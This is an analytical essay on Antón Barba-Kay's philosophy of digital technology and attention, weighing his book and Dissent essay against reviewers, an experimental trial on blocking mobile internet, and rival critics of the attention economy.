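# Antón Barba-Kay on attention, distraction and digital technology

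## The book and its idea of a natural technology

Antón Barba-Kay is a philosopher who writes about how networked devices affect their users, particularly their attention. He received his doctorate from the University of Chicago's Committee on Social Thought in 2013 and taught philosophy at Catholic University until 2022. He then held a chair in the humanities at Deep Springs College, a very small school in eastern California. He has since left that post and, according to Georgetown Law's biography of him, is now a Distinguished Fellow at the law school's Center on Privacy & Technology and a Senior Fellow at the Institute for Practical Ethics at UC San Diego. His academic publications are on nineteenth-century German philosophy. He discusses attention chiefly in a book, *A Web of Our Own Making* (2023), and in *Attention Stuffed*, an essay in the spring 2025 issue of the magazine Dissent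 about critics' disagreement over what has gone wrong with attention.

The book consists of an introduction and five chapters. Barba-Kay first compares digital media with earlier ones, then offers a short theory of technology in general. The long third chapter, *The Sound of Our Own Voice*, is about politics, which he thinks online life undermines. The fourth, *Realities of Our Own Contrivance*, examines the ideals that he believes people pursue through their devices: frictionlessness (the absence of effort, delay or resistance in doing something), obedience and perfection. The last chapter is a letter from a Silicon Valley executive who ridicules Barba-Kay's whole argument and offers him a job. Barba-Kay presents the letter as a real email, but the reviewer for The Point, a magazine of essays and criticism, thinks it is invented. Barba-Kay mentions with some regret that ChatGPT appeared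 just after he had submitted the manuscript, but says he was writing about the long-term tendencies of the digital revolution, not its current products.

A reviewer for Public Discourse paraphrases Barba-Kay's definition of digital technology as standardized electronic information that moves through one enormous network, along with everything people connect to that network, including phones, laptops, watches, home speakers and cars. Barba-Kay treats all of it as a single system, so the term covers both spreadsheets and social media feeds. The attention economy is the business of winning people's time and attention and selling them, mostly to advertisers. According to New Left Review's *Forms of Attention*, this business treats attention as a limited resource, and advertisers, social media companies and streaming services compete for it. Barba-Kay is less interested in this competition than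 in why digital technology wins attention so easily in the first place.

### Measurement and medium

Barba-Kay begins his answer with media in general, arguing in the opening chapter, *Left to Our Own Devices*, that every medium has built-in incentives that favour some kinds of content over others. People learn what succeeds in a medium and produce more of it, without anyone having to intend the result. He gives a political example in a June 2023 comment on page 99 of the book, where he says that online media place a high value on individual choice and a low value on institutional legitimacy and personal authority. The Public Discourse reviewer gives a more everyday example. Someone who counted every step, calorie and breath in the 1950s would have looked deranged, but in the 2020s the same habit passes for self-care. Devices now do the counting, and people find that they care about the numbers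 once they see them.

The argument so far would also apply to newspapers or television. The book's introduction, *This Changes Everything (So What?)*, explains what Barba-Kay thinks is peculiar to digital technology. Considered as a tool, he writes, it does not really do anything. Unlike a wheel or a steam engine, a computer has no particular physical job, so its uses have no obvious limit. Considered as a medium, digital technology puts people in touch with each other, and much of what passes between them is responses, such as answers, clicks and signs of approval. The devices measure those responses as they carry them. Barba-Kay calls this a "synthesis of measurement with medium" and considers it the technology's most distinctive and transformative feature.

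When a grandmother leafs through a photograph album, nobody records which page she lingers over. When she looks at the same pictures in an app and taps a heart under one of them, the tap is both a greeting to her grandson and a database entry that the company running the app can use to decide what she sees next. Matthew Stripling, who reviewed the book for The Review of Metaphysics, describes the same fusion in terms of action. He writes that a single click can send an email, buy groceries or launch a missile, so the line between saying and doing blurs, and the user is at once the consumer and the product. In the attention economy, a firm that sells attention has to know where it goes, and users of such apps supply that knowledge simply by talking to one another.

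### What "natural" means

Barba-Kay next argues that digital technology requires very little of its users. He contrasts it with reading, which is laborious to learn. A child who cannot yet read gets nothing from a page of print, however hard she stares at it. Digital technology, on his account, engages attention as such, without that training. The Public Discourse reviewer gives the example of an infant who can play an iPad game with one finger before she can walk, and can give orders to a digital assistant from her crib once she can talk. Barba-Kay calls this sort of technology "natural" because it is so intuitive that people stop noticing both it and how it changes what they attend to.

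The contrast with literacy is a good one, but it shows only how the tablet differs from the book. An infant can also watch television without instruction. Unlike the television, the tablet responds to her, and its software can record how she responds in turn. The claim about effortless attention therefore depends on the claim about measurement, because ease explains only why the child starts using the tablet, and responsiveness has to explain most of her attention after that.

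Barba-Kay also loads a good deal more onto the word than ease of use. Stripling counts six senses of "natural technology" in the book:

- Its interface is immediate, so that even toddlers manage it.
- It feels like a direct extension of the user's will.
- It keeps its material conditions (the cables, towers and satellites) out of sight.
- It uses the people who use it, through the data it collects.
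- It works on the mind, by changing how people perceive the world more than it changes the world.
- It becomes the model for what counts as neutral, objective thought.

These claims differ greatly in strength. Anyone who has watched a two-year-old use a phone will accept the first. The last is about the direction of a whole culture, and toddlers' skill with phones, however common, would not establish it.

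*The Web of Narcissus* (2025), a review in American Affairs, calls the idea of a natural technology crucial to the book and "somewhat elusive", which seems fair. The review tries to explain it by saying that earlier machines, such as dishwashers, stayed separate from their owners, whereas people may well confuse themselves with their profiles on X. In a passage the review quotes, Barba-Kay says that physical implants would make "no decisive difference". In his view, people have already merged with their devices if they reach for them on waking, put them down only to sleep, and depend on them to reach others and to understand what they themselves are doing. His most ambitious version of the idea, in the page 99 comment, is that digital media are working to erase the boundary between human nature and human design.

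It is odd to call such a technology natural when hardly any of its users could explain how it works, and Barba-Kay is aware of this. In an April 2024 lecture, which the Harvard Gazette reported in *Are you a human?* (2024), he said that people's material circumstances are becoming steadily more opaque to them, and spoke of a new Dark Age. The technology can still seem natural, because people have no reason to ask how something works when it runs smoothly.

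### The mirror

Barba-Kay's favourite image for this is the mirror, which, according to The Point's reviewer, runs through the whole book. A phone appears to show its owner the world, but what it shows has already been sorted according to the owner's wishes. The sorting is hard to see, just as a person looking into a mirror looks at the reflection and not at the glass. Barba-Kay calls this combination "the digital's trick".

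The comparison is close because ordinary mirrors were never neutral either, as the American Affairs review explains. A mirror is supposed to show people as others see them, yet nobody sees a friend as a mere surface. Mirrors made that surface so easy to inspect that they encouraged people to mistake it for the self. The front-facing camera and the filtered selfie continue the process, but users can now adjust the reflection to suit themselves. Barba-Kay extends the point to data, which he describes as a mirror that changes people's judgment of what they see while "seeming only to reflect" it.

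In *Clicks of Desire* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tara Isabella Burton objects that anyone with a phone can look up the life cycle of a fruit fly, the area of Idaho or the fifty-sixth digit of pi, and that none of these depends on what the person would like to be true. Barba-Kay's reply, as Burton reports it, is that information reaches people because they went looking for it, and that its air of objectivity lends support to stories they already wanted to tell. This is persuasive about someone who searches for studies to back up a diet, but much less so about someone who looks up a digit of pi. The mirror metaphor fits how people select and use what they find, but it doesn't follow that everything on a screen is a projection.

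The mirror metaphor has another weakness. As Burton's own description shows, the virtual world consists of choices made by interface designers as well as users, whereas nobody chooses what a bathroom mirror reflects. Barba-Kay does not deny that firms shape what people want, but the metaphor draws attention away from the designers' role.

People also adapt themselves to whatever the device can register. In the Harvard lecture, Barba-Kay's example was the CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell people from bots. At first, users had to copy out squiggly letters. As software got better at reading them, the letters had to get squigglier, until, by the figures he cited from a 2014 Google study, software could solve 99.8 percent of the puzzles and only 33 percent of people could. The test has to be rote and free of context so that a machine can mark it, but machines are best at such tasks,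 so people end up having to prove they are human by doing something mechanical that bots do better.

### A difference in kind?

Barba-Kay thinks that digital technology differs from television in kind, not just in how much it offers. "Our largest problems are all problems in kind", he writes, in a line that Merion West's review of *A Web of Our Own Making* (2024) quotes, and he traces them to the structure of digital technology itself. Moderation might cure problems of degree, but it can only reduce problems that come from the structure.

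Some of Barba-Kay's own material suggests that digital technology differs from earlier technologies in degree rather than in kind. In *Led by Our Own Lights*, the chapter on technology in general, he denies that technology is an independent force that drives history. He thinks it feels like one because inventions arrive faster than societies can settle norms for using them. That gap has been widening throughout the modern period, and anxiety about new tools is just as old. Stripling reports his example of the car, which people adopted for ease of travel but which reorganized cities until life without it became hard to imagine. These points make digital technology look like the latest and fastest case of something familiar. A passage quoted in The European Conservative's *The Digital Apocalypse Is Here* also describes a difference in speed, which is a difference of degree. Barba-Kay observes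 there that societies had decades or centuries to absorb the printing press, while digital technology remade daily life in about twenty years. He adds that a twelve-year-old and a fifty-year-old may now be further apart than ancient Egyptians who lived a thousand years from each other.

At Harvard, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter asked Barba-Kay whether people had not also announced the end of human nature when the car and the transcontinental railroad arrived. Barba-Kay answered that the digital effects are qualitatively different, because it is transformative to have something that takes no time at all to get from A to B. This reply is weak, because the telegraph had already carried messages across continents almost instantly in the nineteenth century.

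Barba-Kay has a better answer in the union of measurement and medium. This too has forerunners, since broadcasters have long estimated their audiences from samples and shops have long kept records of what they sold. But a ratings survey was separate from the programme and could not rearrange it for one viewer as she watched. A networked device measures each person's exchange with it and can alter that exchange while it is under way. Whether this is a new kind of thing or a very large change of degree is partly a matter of taste. The American Affairs reviewer answers the complaint that there is nothing new under the sun without insisting on a difference in kind, noting that four inches of water will nourish a plant that four feet would drown. That defence preserves most of Barba-Kay's alarm but gives up his claim that the technology is new in kind.

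The same reviewer doubts that digital technology is a single system. Excel and Instagram both turn life into data, but the reviewer sees no reason to expect the same harm from each, and suspects that Barba-Kay is really worried about the technology's social uses. This seems right, and the argument from measurement and medium supports it, because a spreadsheet that one person keeps at home measures plenty but doesn't connect people. Atla's review of *A Web of Our Own Making*, written for theological librarians, raises a related question about what the account implies for the many people who have no significant access to digital technology. The technology is not yet second nature to them, as it is to people in affluent countries.

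The most searching objection is to the word "natural." The Point's reviewer, writing in May 2024, suspects that Barba-Kay underestimates the staying power of human nature, and cites Horace's remark that nature returns even when driven out with a pitchfork. The reviewer's evidence is the horrified reaction to a recent Apple commercial for the iPad Pro, which led the company to apologize. The reviewer also worries that critics who call the digital natural concede the idea of nature to the executive in the last chapter, who would welcome it. The reviewer suggests saying instead that digital technology is neither natural nor unnatural, and that much still depends on the hopes people place in it.

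Barba-Kay can partly answer this objection, because he usually puts the word "natural" in quotation marks and mostly means that the technology feels natural. But he also says that it is erasing the line between what is given and what people make, and the objection does apply to that claim. The Public Discourse reviewer raises a related problem. Barba-Kay calls the digital revolution dehumanizing, but he also holds that what people have meant by humanity varies. If nothing about human beings is fixed, it is unclear what they could be losing. He seems to need at least some of the permanent human nature that The Point's reviewer accuses him of neglecting.

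The Point's reviewer then concedes much to Barba-Kay. Even if human nature is permanent, the reviewer writes, its permanence is "practically compatible" with a life that the phone has taken over, and knowing that one could live otherwise may be worth little to someone who doesn't. Apple's apology was not strong evidence against this, since people can be disgusted by a commercial and keep using the product. The reviewer checks the phone before speaking to anyone in the morning, and goes for a run to get offline but then uploads it to Strava, an app that logs exercise. At Deep Springs, where there is no cell service, the reviewer still sometimes reaches into a pocket without knowing what for. These habits illustrate Barba-Kay's account more than they test it, since they are those of one person, who discloses having taught there alongside him.

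## What screens do to concentration, presence and leisure

Daniel Witt, reviewing the book in Salvo's *Caught in a Web*, notes that Barba-Kay complains about people's inability to concentrate, but that this isn't his main concern. His more unusual claim is that people lose themselves in a phone much as a musician gets lost in a piece of music, but that the resemblance is misleading.

### Absorption without effort

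Barba-Kay, quoted by Witt, calls internet use a "simulation of an experience of total commitment". He means something like being "in the zone", fully absorbed in a difficult task. Digital activity supplies, on demand, "the satisfaction of unlocking, of solving, of overcoming clear-cut obstacles". Witt contrasts this with playing an instrument or tackling a home repair, which require some skill and discipline before they become absorbing.

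A pianist learning a sonata may spend weeks getting one passage wrong. Being bored with the passage doesn't make it any easier, and everyone in the house can hear her mistakes. By the time she loses herself in the music, she has become good enough to play it, and in a few months she will manage pieces that are too hard for her now. Someone scrolling through short videos can lose himself within a minute. He can skip any clip that bores him, there is no way to scroll badly, and he is no better at anything after two hours of it.

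The European Conservative's reviewer also compares scrolling with playing a piano concerto, and describes deciding in bed to watch one more YouTube video, then realising that two hours have passed. The reviewer says people may feel guilty about that, but not about staying up late to read or pray. Guilt is poor evidence, since people feel it about whatever pastimes their neighbours look down on, which once included reading novels. Barba-Kay gives a better explanation when he writes that online "the satisfaction of being connected overwhelms the significance of its contents". People still feel that they are paying total attention, but what they are paying attention to hardly matters.

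He compares such experiences to junk food. As Witt reports the comparison, people keep craving more because the food lacks nutrition. A bag of crisps doesn't end hunger the way a proper meal does, so the eater wants another. But the comparison assumes that these experiences lack something equivalent to nutrition, which Barba-Kay needs to show. A nutritionist can measure what crisps lack without asking whether anybody craves them, and nobody has a similar test for how people spend an evening's attention.

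The claim also doesn't hold for everything covered by his definition of digital technology, which includes every networked device. People play serious chess online and learn to program on laptops, and mistakes have consequences in both. A thriller, by contrast, can absorb anyone who can read. His account of absorption fits feeds and casual games much better than screens in general.

### What experiments can measure

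Whether phones weaken the ability to concentrate is a separate question that researchers can test. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long randomized trial with 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, whose average age was 32. For two weeks, an app blocked all internet access on each participant's phone. Calls and texts still worked, and participants could go online on a laptop or tablet. One group had the internet blocked for the first two weeks and the other for the last two.

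The researchers measured sustained attention with a five-minute computer task. Participants pressed the space bar when they saw a city and held back when they saw a mountain, which appeared one time in ten. The score, called d-prime, measures how well someone tells the two apart. In the group that blocked first, the average rose from 2.75 to 2.91. The waiting group's average barely changed over that period, then rose from 2.81 to 3.00 when its turn came. Average daily screen time in the first group roughly halved, from 314 minutes to 161.

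Castelo and colleagues say the gain is about as large as ten years of age-related decline, but the standardized effect was small, at 0.23, and 58.5 percent of participants improved. The effect was hardly larger, at 0.26, among those who kept the block in place for at least ten of the fourteen days. This is a little odd if the block itself caused the gain, although the researchers suggest that using the phone less may be enough.

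Expectations may also have affected the results. Participants knew the study was about smartphones and well-being, and 83 percent already wanted to use their phones less. In the first two weeks, even the waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention, although their phones worked as before and their screen time fell by only 14 minutes a day. Their scores on the computer task did not improve, which is a good reason to trust the task more than the questionnaires.

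Most research on short videos relies on questionnaires. *Taming the endless scroll* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026), a review of 42 studies of people aged 25 or under, found that heavy viewing was associated with more inattention and impulsivity and with poorer working memory. But 88 percent of the studies were cross-sectional, observing people at a single point in time, and none used logs from the devices. The studies' definitions of excessive use ranged from more than two hours a day to more than seven. The reviewers rated the certainty of 12 studies as low and of the other 30 as very low. They also give the number of participants as 46,912 in the abstract but 29,600 in the main text.

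Such studies cannot show whether videos weaken attention or whether inattentive people watch more videos. In one of them, a survey of 563 Chinese students, inattention was associated with boredom and boredom with problematic viewing, which fits the second explanation. The same problem affects *Feeds, feelings, and focus*, a meta-analysis of research on short videos by Nguyen, Walters and colleagues (2025). According to esanum's *TikTok and Co*, they too warn that many of the studies they analysed are cross-sectional, and they call for experiments.

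A survey of 659 Chinese adolescents in Ebster and colleagues' review comes closer to what Barba-Kay says about absorption. The video app's quality as a system did more to produce flow, the state of being carried along by an activity, than the quality of its information. He would predict roughly this if the satisfaction of being connected matters more than the content. The survey relied on self-reports, though, and cannot show that the flow these adolescents reported was worth less than a pianist's.

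The trial cannot show this either. Its task, telling cities from mountains, tests how well people can concentrate, and Barba-Kay cares at least as much about what they give their attention to. Someone could do very well on the task and then spend the evening engrossed in a feed. The trial does give good reason to think that constant internet access slightly reduces people's ability to concentrate, though how is unclear. Participants slept slightly more and spent more time offline during the block, but neither change explained the gain in attention.

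### Presence and the loss of shame

Barba-Kay thinks being present with someone involves more than exchanging messages, because the other person can see us, answer back and refuse to do what we want. Shame is part of his argument. In a passage quoted in The Point, he calls the internet a "faceless medium", in which people see without being seen. He describes shame as "an experience of seeing others seeing us", which shows when people blush or hang their heads. He argues that people online offer others "a face that cannot blush" because they are always on display but never present.

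Suppose a man mocks a colleague's presentation across a table. He sees her face fall, she sees that he has noticed, and he may well go red. If he posts the remark online instead, he sees how many people like it. He may learn later that he hurt her, but he doesn't have to sit there while she looks at him.

People whom strangers denounce online often feel terrible shame, so the claim that the internet is shameless is literally false. American Affairs' reviewer notes that quarrels on Twitter can wreck jobs and marriages. The claim is more accurate about the people doing the denouncing and how easily they can leave. Community, Barba-Kay writes, needs "a setting in which we must inescapably work out our differences". On X, the reviewer says, a user can mute or block anyone tiresome and carry on with the rest of the conversation. The reviewer draws a comparison with physics, where friction makes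 things stick. People come to depend on one another by putting up with one another, so an app that spares them the trouble also removes a reason to stay.

Barba-Kay thinks the phone offers a substitute for the other person. When he reaches for it, he writes, "I'm only ever waiting for it to be you", but he finds "only ever me again". The device seems to know him because its responses fit his preferences, but it is entirely at his "flattering disposal". In The New Atlantis, Burton picks out Barba-Kay's example of ASMR videos, in which performers playing a boyfriend or a doctor deliver "purring monologues of care". The viewer hears someone looking after him, but the performer doesn't know he exists and cannot get tired of him. Barba-Kay holds that people discover themselves to be "real and at stake" only in relation to something that exceeds them, and a video the viewer can pause does not exceed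 him.

An obvious objection is that a screen sometimes does put us in touch with a real person, and a sister can be as difficult by text as in person. Castelo and colleagues' trial bears on this because its app blocked the internet but left calls and texts alone. Participants spent about as much time calling and texting as before. They reported more time on a group of offline activities that included seeing people in person, and they felt somewhat more connected to others. So any harm seems to come more from the feed and the browser than from calls and texts, which is a narrower conclusion than Barba-Kay's.

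The trial provides little evidence about presence itself, because it measured connection with a three-item questionnaire about how participants felt. A devoted viewer of ASMR videos might score well on it. Barba-Kay would say that the device is good at producing exactly this feeling of connection.

### Measured leisure

Readers have to infer Barba-Kay's view of leisure from scattered remarks about walking, self-tracking and going offline. Leisure in this sense is time spent on something for its own sake, unlike rest that prepares people for work or serves some measured goal.

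Burton reports Barba-Kay's observation that counting steps distorts a person's relationship with a simple country walk. A walk that would otherwise go well if the weather held and the company was good now also has a step total, which can fall short. The walker may add a lap of the car park that she would never have done for pleasure. The Public Discourse reviewer describes the result as a life that people "optimize" rather than live. Efficiency comes to define the good life at the expense of nobility, contemplation and piety, which no device can count.

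Going offline doesn't make a walk what it used to be. Barba-Kay writes that the friction of offline life has become something people must actively prefer, and perhaps quantify, as "a salutary attentional spinach". People who once read on the train because they had a book and nothing else to do now read because it is good for them, and may log the pages. In a line that Burton quotes, Barba-Kay says that people once opted out of reality, for example by taking drugs, and must now think about "how to opt in to it".

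Castelo and colleagues' findings could easily become another reason to pursue leisure because it is healthy. Anyone who puts the phone away to win back ten years of attention is treating an evening with a book as medicine. Participants reported spending more time on offline activities, including books and hobbies, but the researchers did not ask whether they enjoyed these for their own sake.

An older tradition also held that leisure takes discipline. *Leisure*, a chapter in Kevin Hood Gary's book on boredom, traces this tradition from Aristotle through Aquinas to the twentieth-century writers Simone Weil and Josef Pieper. On this view, people need practices to guard against acedia, a kind of spiritual sloth that empty free time invites. Barba-Kay similarly suggests that undivided attention is a discipline, but he doubts that people can keep up a discipline once an easier alternative is always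 at hand.

### Why optional effort is hard to keep up

His example is the journey to work. Before cars, someone who lives two miles from the office walks or rides a horse. The walk may be dull, but he doesn't have to decide to take it. When cars arrive, people marvel at them for a while, and then driving becomes "what is done". He can still walk, but now he has to choose to every morning, in the rain as well as the sun, with what Barba-Kay calls "cussed stoicism". Nobody will think less of him if he drives, and he can't easily explain to his colleagues what he gains by walking. Eventually the effort seems arbitrary. Barba-Kay concludes that "once friction becomes optional, it is no longer a living option", because people cannot bear to feel that their effort is unnecessary.

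A woman reading a novel in the evening with her phone on the arm of the chair has to decide again at every dull page whether to keep reading. Forty years ago she might have watched television instead, but once she had settled on the book, she would simply have read through the dull pages. A glance at the phone takes a second or two, so no single glance seems worth resisting. But she has to resist many times to finish the chapter, because one glance is enough to make her lose the thread, and nobody is there to see her give in. She can leave the phone in another room, but then she has had to arrange her evening around not using it.

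The commuting example seems to prove too much, however, because almost all leisure is optional effort, and plenty of people happily play the piano or climb hills without having to. Barba-Kay can answer that walking to work was a means of getting there, which the car does better, whereas playing the piano has no quicker substitute because the playing is the point. The phone will usually work better than a novel for passing the time, but it cannot replace a novel that someone reads because she wants to read it. His argument therefore applies to leisure proper only if life with a phone teaches people to treat every book as a way of passing the time. He plainly thinks it does, but the commuting example doesn't establish this.

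Castelo and colleagues' trial supports him better here than on absorption. Most participants wanted to use their phones less, and all had agreed to block the internet on them for two weeks, using an app the researchers gave them for free. Yet only 266 of the 467 set up the block, and only 119 kept it going for ten days or more. Weakness of will may not be the only reason, since the researchers paid participants whether or not they complied, and a phone without internet is inconvenient for anyone who relies on it for maps or tickets.

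The passage about commuting also suggests a remedy. Barba-Kay says that it is hard to hold out "when it's just up to you", which implies that it would be easier if the decision were not left to the individual. The Point's reviewer reports that the students at Deep Springs banned the internet during both of the reviewer's stays there. Under such a ban, a student does not have to decide every evening to stay offline. Adrian Ward, one of the trial's researchers, makes a milder proposal in McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, suggesting that employers might let their staff vote on using apps that limit mobile internet.

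### What dehumanization takes away

Barba-Kay thinks these losses amount to something worse than distraction, and calls the digital revolution a "dehumanizing force". As the Public Discourse reviewer objects, that word is hard to reconcile with his view that humanity varies. Barba-Kay also writes that "there can be no neutral measure of what is good for us". If both claims are right, a person who scrolls all evening may be a new variety of human being, and Barba-Kay's complaint would only express a preference for the old variety.

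The reviewer adds that Barba-Kay doesn't write as if he believed human nature was this variable. He appeals to "our dignity as human beings" and to the "heart's desire", phrases that sound to the reviewer like Aristotle or Aquinas. Near the end of the book, he says that the technological age presses people to ask what they are. The reviewer finds that question incoherent, or at least badly put, if humanity has no stable nature.

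Part of this objection rests on reading too much into Barba-Kay's words. When he denies that there is a *neutral* measure of the good, he may mean only that nobody can judge between lives from outside all of them. Some lives could still be better than others. Variety does not rule out loss either. Human languages differ enormously, and a person who loses the power of speech has still lost something human.

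His best reply, though, comes from his account of presence. In a passage that American Affairs quotes, he writes that people are "looking to find ourselves" and keep failing and remaking themselves in the attempt. If that search is what he means by humanity, its results can vary from one age to another while the need for it remains. People search by encountering others and things that they do not control. Atla's reviewer reads the book's alternative to digital life similarly, as insisting on encounters in which people find both themselves and something other than themselves. A technology that gives people back their own preferences would then be dehumanizing because it ends the search early, whatever they might have found.

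This reply makes sense of the word "dehumanizing", but it concedes part of the reviewer's objection. It assumes that human beings in every age need to find out what they are and cannot do it alone. That is a claim about human nature, though a thin one, and Barba-Kay would have to defend it against someone who is content with the phone and feels no such need.

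## Where he parts from other critics of the attention economy

Most critics of the attention economy think somebody, such as a company or a designer, is wronging the people who use phones, so they don't need a theory of human nature. Barba-Kay rarely names a culprit. The reviewer for American Affairs finds no screeds in his book against the "tyranny of Big Tech" and says that its protagonists are all of us. This leaves him open to criticism from writers who doubt that everyone is suffering from the same thing, or from anything.

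### Three rival accounts

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, blames an economic order that she calls surveillance capitalism. She defines it, in a passage quoted by a reviewer in *Digital powers*, as an order that "claims human experience as free raw material" for hidden commercial practices. Companies record what people do, use the records to predict what they will do next, and sell the predictions to other businesses. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, calls this "what happened when US democracy stood down". Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, argues that because people created this economic order, democracies can debate it, constrain it or even outlaw it.

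The television journalist Chris Hayes, author of *The Sirens' Call*, also separates the technology from the business. He told David Klion in *Chris Hayes Wants Your Attention* (2025) that he and his friends used to message each other in a computer lab from five feet apart, which they found hilarious and which he compares to passing notes. He thinks the early internet left people with far fewer wasted minutes to regret, because rich and sophisticated companies had not yet built it to make money from their attention.

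The Friends of Attention, a coalition of artists, activists and writers, call the attention economy "human fracking". In e-flux's *Machinic Attention and Its Adversaries* (2026), they argue that the problem is exploitation rather than phones themselves, just as it was exploitation rather than steam engines in the mills of the industrial revolution. They also think the industry depends on a false idea of attention. In *The Multi-Trillion-Dollar Battle for Your Attention Is Built on a Lie* (2026), three of them, Burnett, Loh and Schmidt, trace that idea to psychology laboratories. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied how well airmen could watch a radar screen for submarines. He had recruits watch a clock whose hand occasionally skipped ahead, and after about half an hour they started to miss many of the skips. The Friends think such research reduced attention to staying on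 task in front of a machine, which companies could then measure and sell.

James Williams, a philosopher and former advertising strategist at Google, is more concerned with autonomy. Someone picks up her phone to check a train time and puts it down twenty minutes later without having checked. The app that distracted her has done well by its maker's standards. Williams (2018) argues in *Freedom of Attention* that such frustrations threaten people's "authorship" of their own lives. He compares designers to Alexander the Great, who stood in Diogenes' light because it hadn't occurred to him to ask, and doesn't accuse them of malice. His position is attractive because judging a technology by its user's own aims requires no view about which activities are worthwhile.

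Williams refuses to weigh the harms against the benefits because he thinks nobody should accept technology that works against its users. He also says that demanding randomized trials before reform is like demanding proof that an approaching army has bullets in its guns. The comparison is poor because people often disagree about whether a particular design works against its users, and a trial could help to settle that.

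Other writers doubt that there is a crisis. Susanna Paasonen, in *Distracted Present, Golden Past?*, points out that Thoreau was already complaining about the distracting telegraph in 1854. She argues that attention depends on the task, so nobody can measure an average attention span or show that it has shrunk. The same person may flick restlessly through Snapchat and then play an online game for hours, and some of the bestselling novel series of recent decades run to thousands of pages. Those sales are evidence against the idea that nobody can concentrate any more, though they don't show how many people have given up on long books. Paasonen also objects that stories of decline assume a better past, when for most people the past meant fewer rights and less of a voice.

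Sam Jennings (2026), a writer and musician, thinks the word "attention" causes much of the harm. In Jennings's view, people have learned to treat attention as a resource, so they worry about it constantly and are less able to think about anything else. In one of Jennings's examples, a parent asks ChatGPT whether to limit a child's screen time and then spends two hours refining the responses.

### *Attention Stuffed*

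Barba-Kay's essay for Dissent begins with the point that everybody agrees attention has gone wrong. The complaint has become a genre, he writes, with obligatory quotations from Pascal and home remedies such as meditation. He is surprised by how little the critics agree about solutions. Cory Doctorow wants more competition among digital services. Zuboff hopes that people will recommit to the liberal social contract. Richard Seymour describes the pathologies of social media with "searing accuracy" and then recommends state-run versions of the same services. The People's Bid for TikTok would give users ownership of their digital identities but promises not to change their experience of the app. Hayes, by Barba-Kay's account, ends up recommending printed newspapers and walks. Barba-Kay calls all these proposals "reassuring non-solutions".

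He is right about the TikTok bid, because if the experience is the problem, a new owner who promises not to change it offers very little. He is less fair to Zuboff, since outlawing a business model would be much more than a renewal of vows. Hayes also suggests more than walks. He told Klion that a rebellion against the attention business could spread as the organic food movement did, starting with a small elite and eventually changing American food culture.

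Barba-Kay thinks the critics disagree about remedies because they disagree about what the problem is. He accepts that people are losing the capacity to read deeply and remember what they learn, but says that such facts "don't add up to an account of what is wrong with this change". Few people today can recite a long poem or multiply large numbers in their heads, and hardly anyone worries about it. To show that the decline of deep reading is worse than these losses, a critic has to explain what deep reading is good for. He says this leads to questions about who we are and what we should do with our lives.

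According to the essay's subtitle, our future rests on "our capacity to make digital technology more boring". This remedy is surprising from Barba-Kay, who wrote *A Web of Our Own Making* and has so little patience with reform.

### Commerce or the medium

We can use Seymour's proposal to test whether commerce or the medium is to blame. If a government ran a short-video app with public money and no advertisements, the app would sell no predictions, and much of Zuboff's complaint would no longer apply. Nobody would earn more if a viewer stayed up an extra hour. The state would now hold the records, which is not clearly better. The Point quotes Barba-Kay's description of China as "the first fully developed digitocracy". But viewers would still have an endless supply of clips, chosen by software that learns from their responses, and they could still mock a stranger without seeing the stranger's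 face.

The managers would also have to convince taxpayers that people used the service, and viewing time would be the easiest evidence to produce. Such figures can affect how people judge their own work. When Hayes wrote for The Nation, he and his colleagues could judge an article's quality without asking how many people had read it. In cable news, everybody saw everybody else's ratings every day, which he told Klion felt like getting a report card. Public broadcasters look at ratings too, so Barba-Kay's point about measurement applies to them as well as to commercial cable news. In a passage quoted in American Affairs, he says that people know numbers leave things out but feel "an irresistible temptation not to know this".

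Hayes concedes that people might use even a non-exploitative internet compulsively, so he and Barba-Kay are closer than the essay suggests. They still differ over how much of the harm would remain on a public feed. Probably a good deal less would remain than Barba-Kay implies, because companies invest heavily in making their feeds hard to stop using and a public service would have less reason to. Hayes's memories of the computer lab are weak evidence for this, since computers then were also slow and stayed in the lab when he went home.

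The American Affairs reviewer has better evidence. The same network carries group chats, which resemble ordinary conversation among friends, and podcasts that hold people's attention for hours. The reviewer suspects that an Instagram without filters would be far less toxic and far less profitable. If designs within one medium differ this much, the medium alone can't determine how much harm people suffer, and the profit motive helps explain why the worse designs win. Barba-Kay says very little about this, as the reviewer complains.

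Barba-Kay dismisses policy proposals as polite requests that a whirlwind "shift its trajectory a little to the left". The reviewer answers that politicians have hardly tried asking, citing age checks on pornography sites as an example. The US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring such checks in June 2025, a few months after the review appeared. That law covers only one kind of website and doesn't refute Barba-Kay, but it shows that legislators can add friction to a medium whose makers keep removing it.

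### What counts as harm

Suppose that after a year the woman with the train timetable stops minding and looks forward to her evenings of scrolling. Williams now has less to object to, because the app serves an aim that she endorses. He can reply that the app produced the aim, but then he has to say which influences on a person's aims are legitimate, since her friends and her school have shaped them too. Barba-Kay would think that her situation had got worse. Williams wants technology that is "on our side", but Barba-Kay would see a device that carried out its owner's wishes perfectly as the most complete mirror.

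The Friends of Attention are nearer to him on this point. They don't want to win back the ability that Mackworth's clock measured, and Burnett and colleagues quote Simone Weil's view that truth, beauty and goodness result from applying one's full attention to an object. But in their manifesto for e-flux, they say they aren't there to tell people what to do with their attention, which leaves them unable to say what is wrong with giving it to a feed. Public Seminar's reviewer of their book notes that they say the benefits of reclaiming attention can't be "pinned down", and that they treat all offline attention as good. Yet offline attention can also be bad, as when someone spends an afternoon going over an old grudge.

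Barba-Kay at least has a standard by which an afternoon spent nursing a grudge is wasted. In The New Atlantis, Burton reads him as holding that love is attention to what lies outside the self. This standard is vague and would be hard to apply to a crossword or a detective novel, but it offers an answer to the question that, according to his essay, the facts of decline leave open.

Jennings answers that question too, perhaps without meaning to. Jennings ends the article by advising readers to find some real literature and stop paying so much attention to themselves. This advice assumes that literature deserves people's time more than the feed does, a value judgment that no study of attention spans could supply. Jennings objects more to the vocabulary of the crisis than to Barba-Kay's worry.

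Paasonen's objection is more serious for him, because she distrusts accounts in which technology affects a single "we" in the same way. A gay teenager in a village in 1985 may have had plenty of undivided attention but nobody to talk to. Barba-Kay doesn't deny that the internet frees people, and Burton quotes him calling digital technology "our most vivid instrument of freedom". But judging whether that teenager has gained more than he has lost requires looking at different lives separately, and an account of a single "we" makes that difficult.

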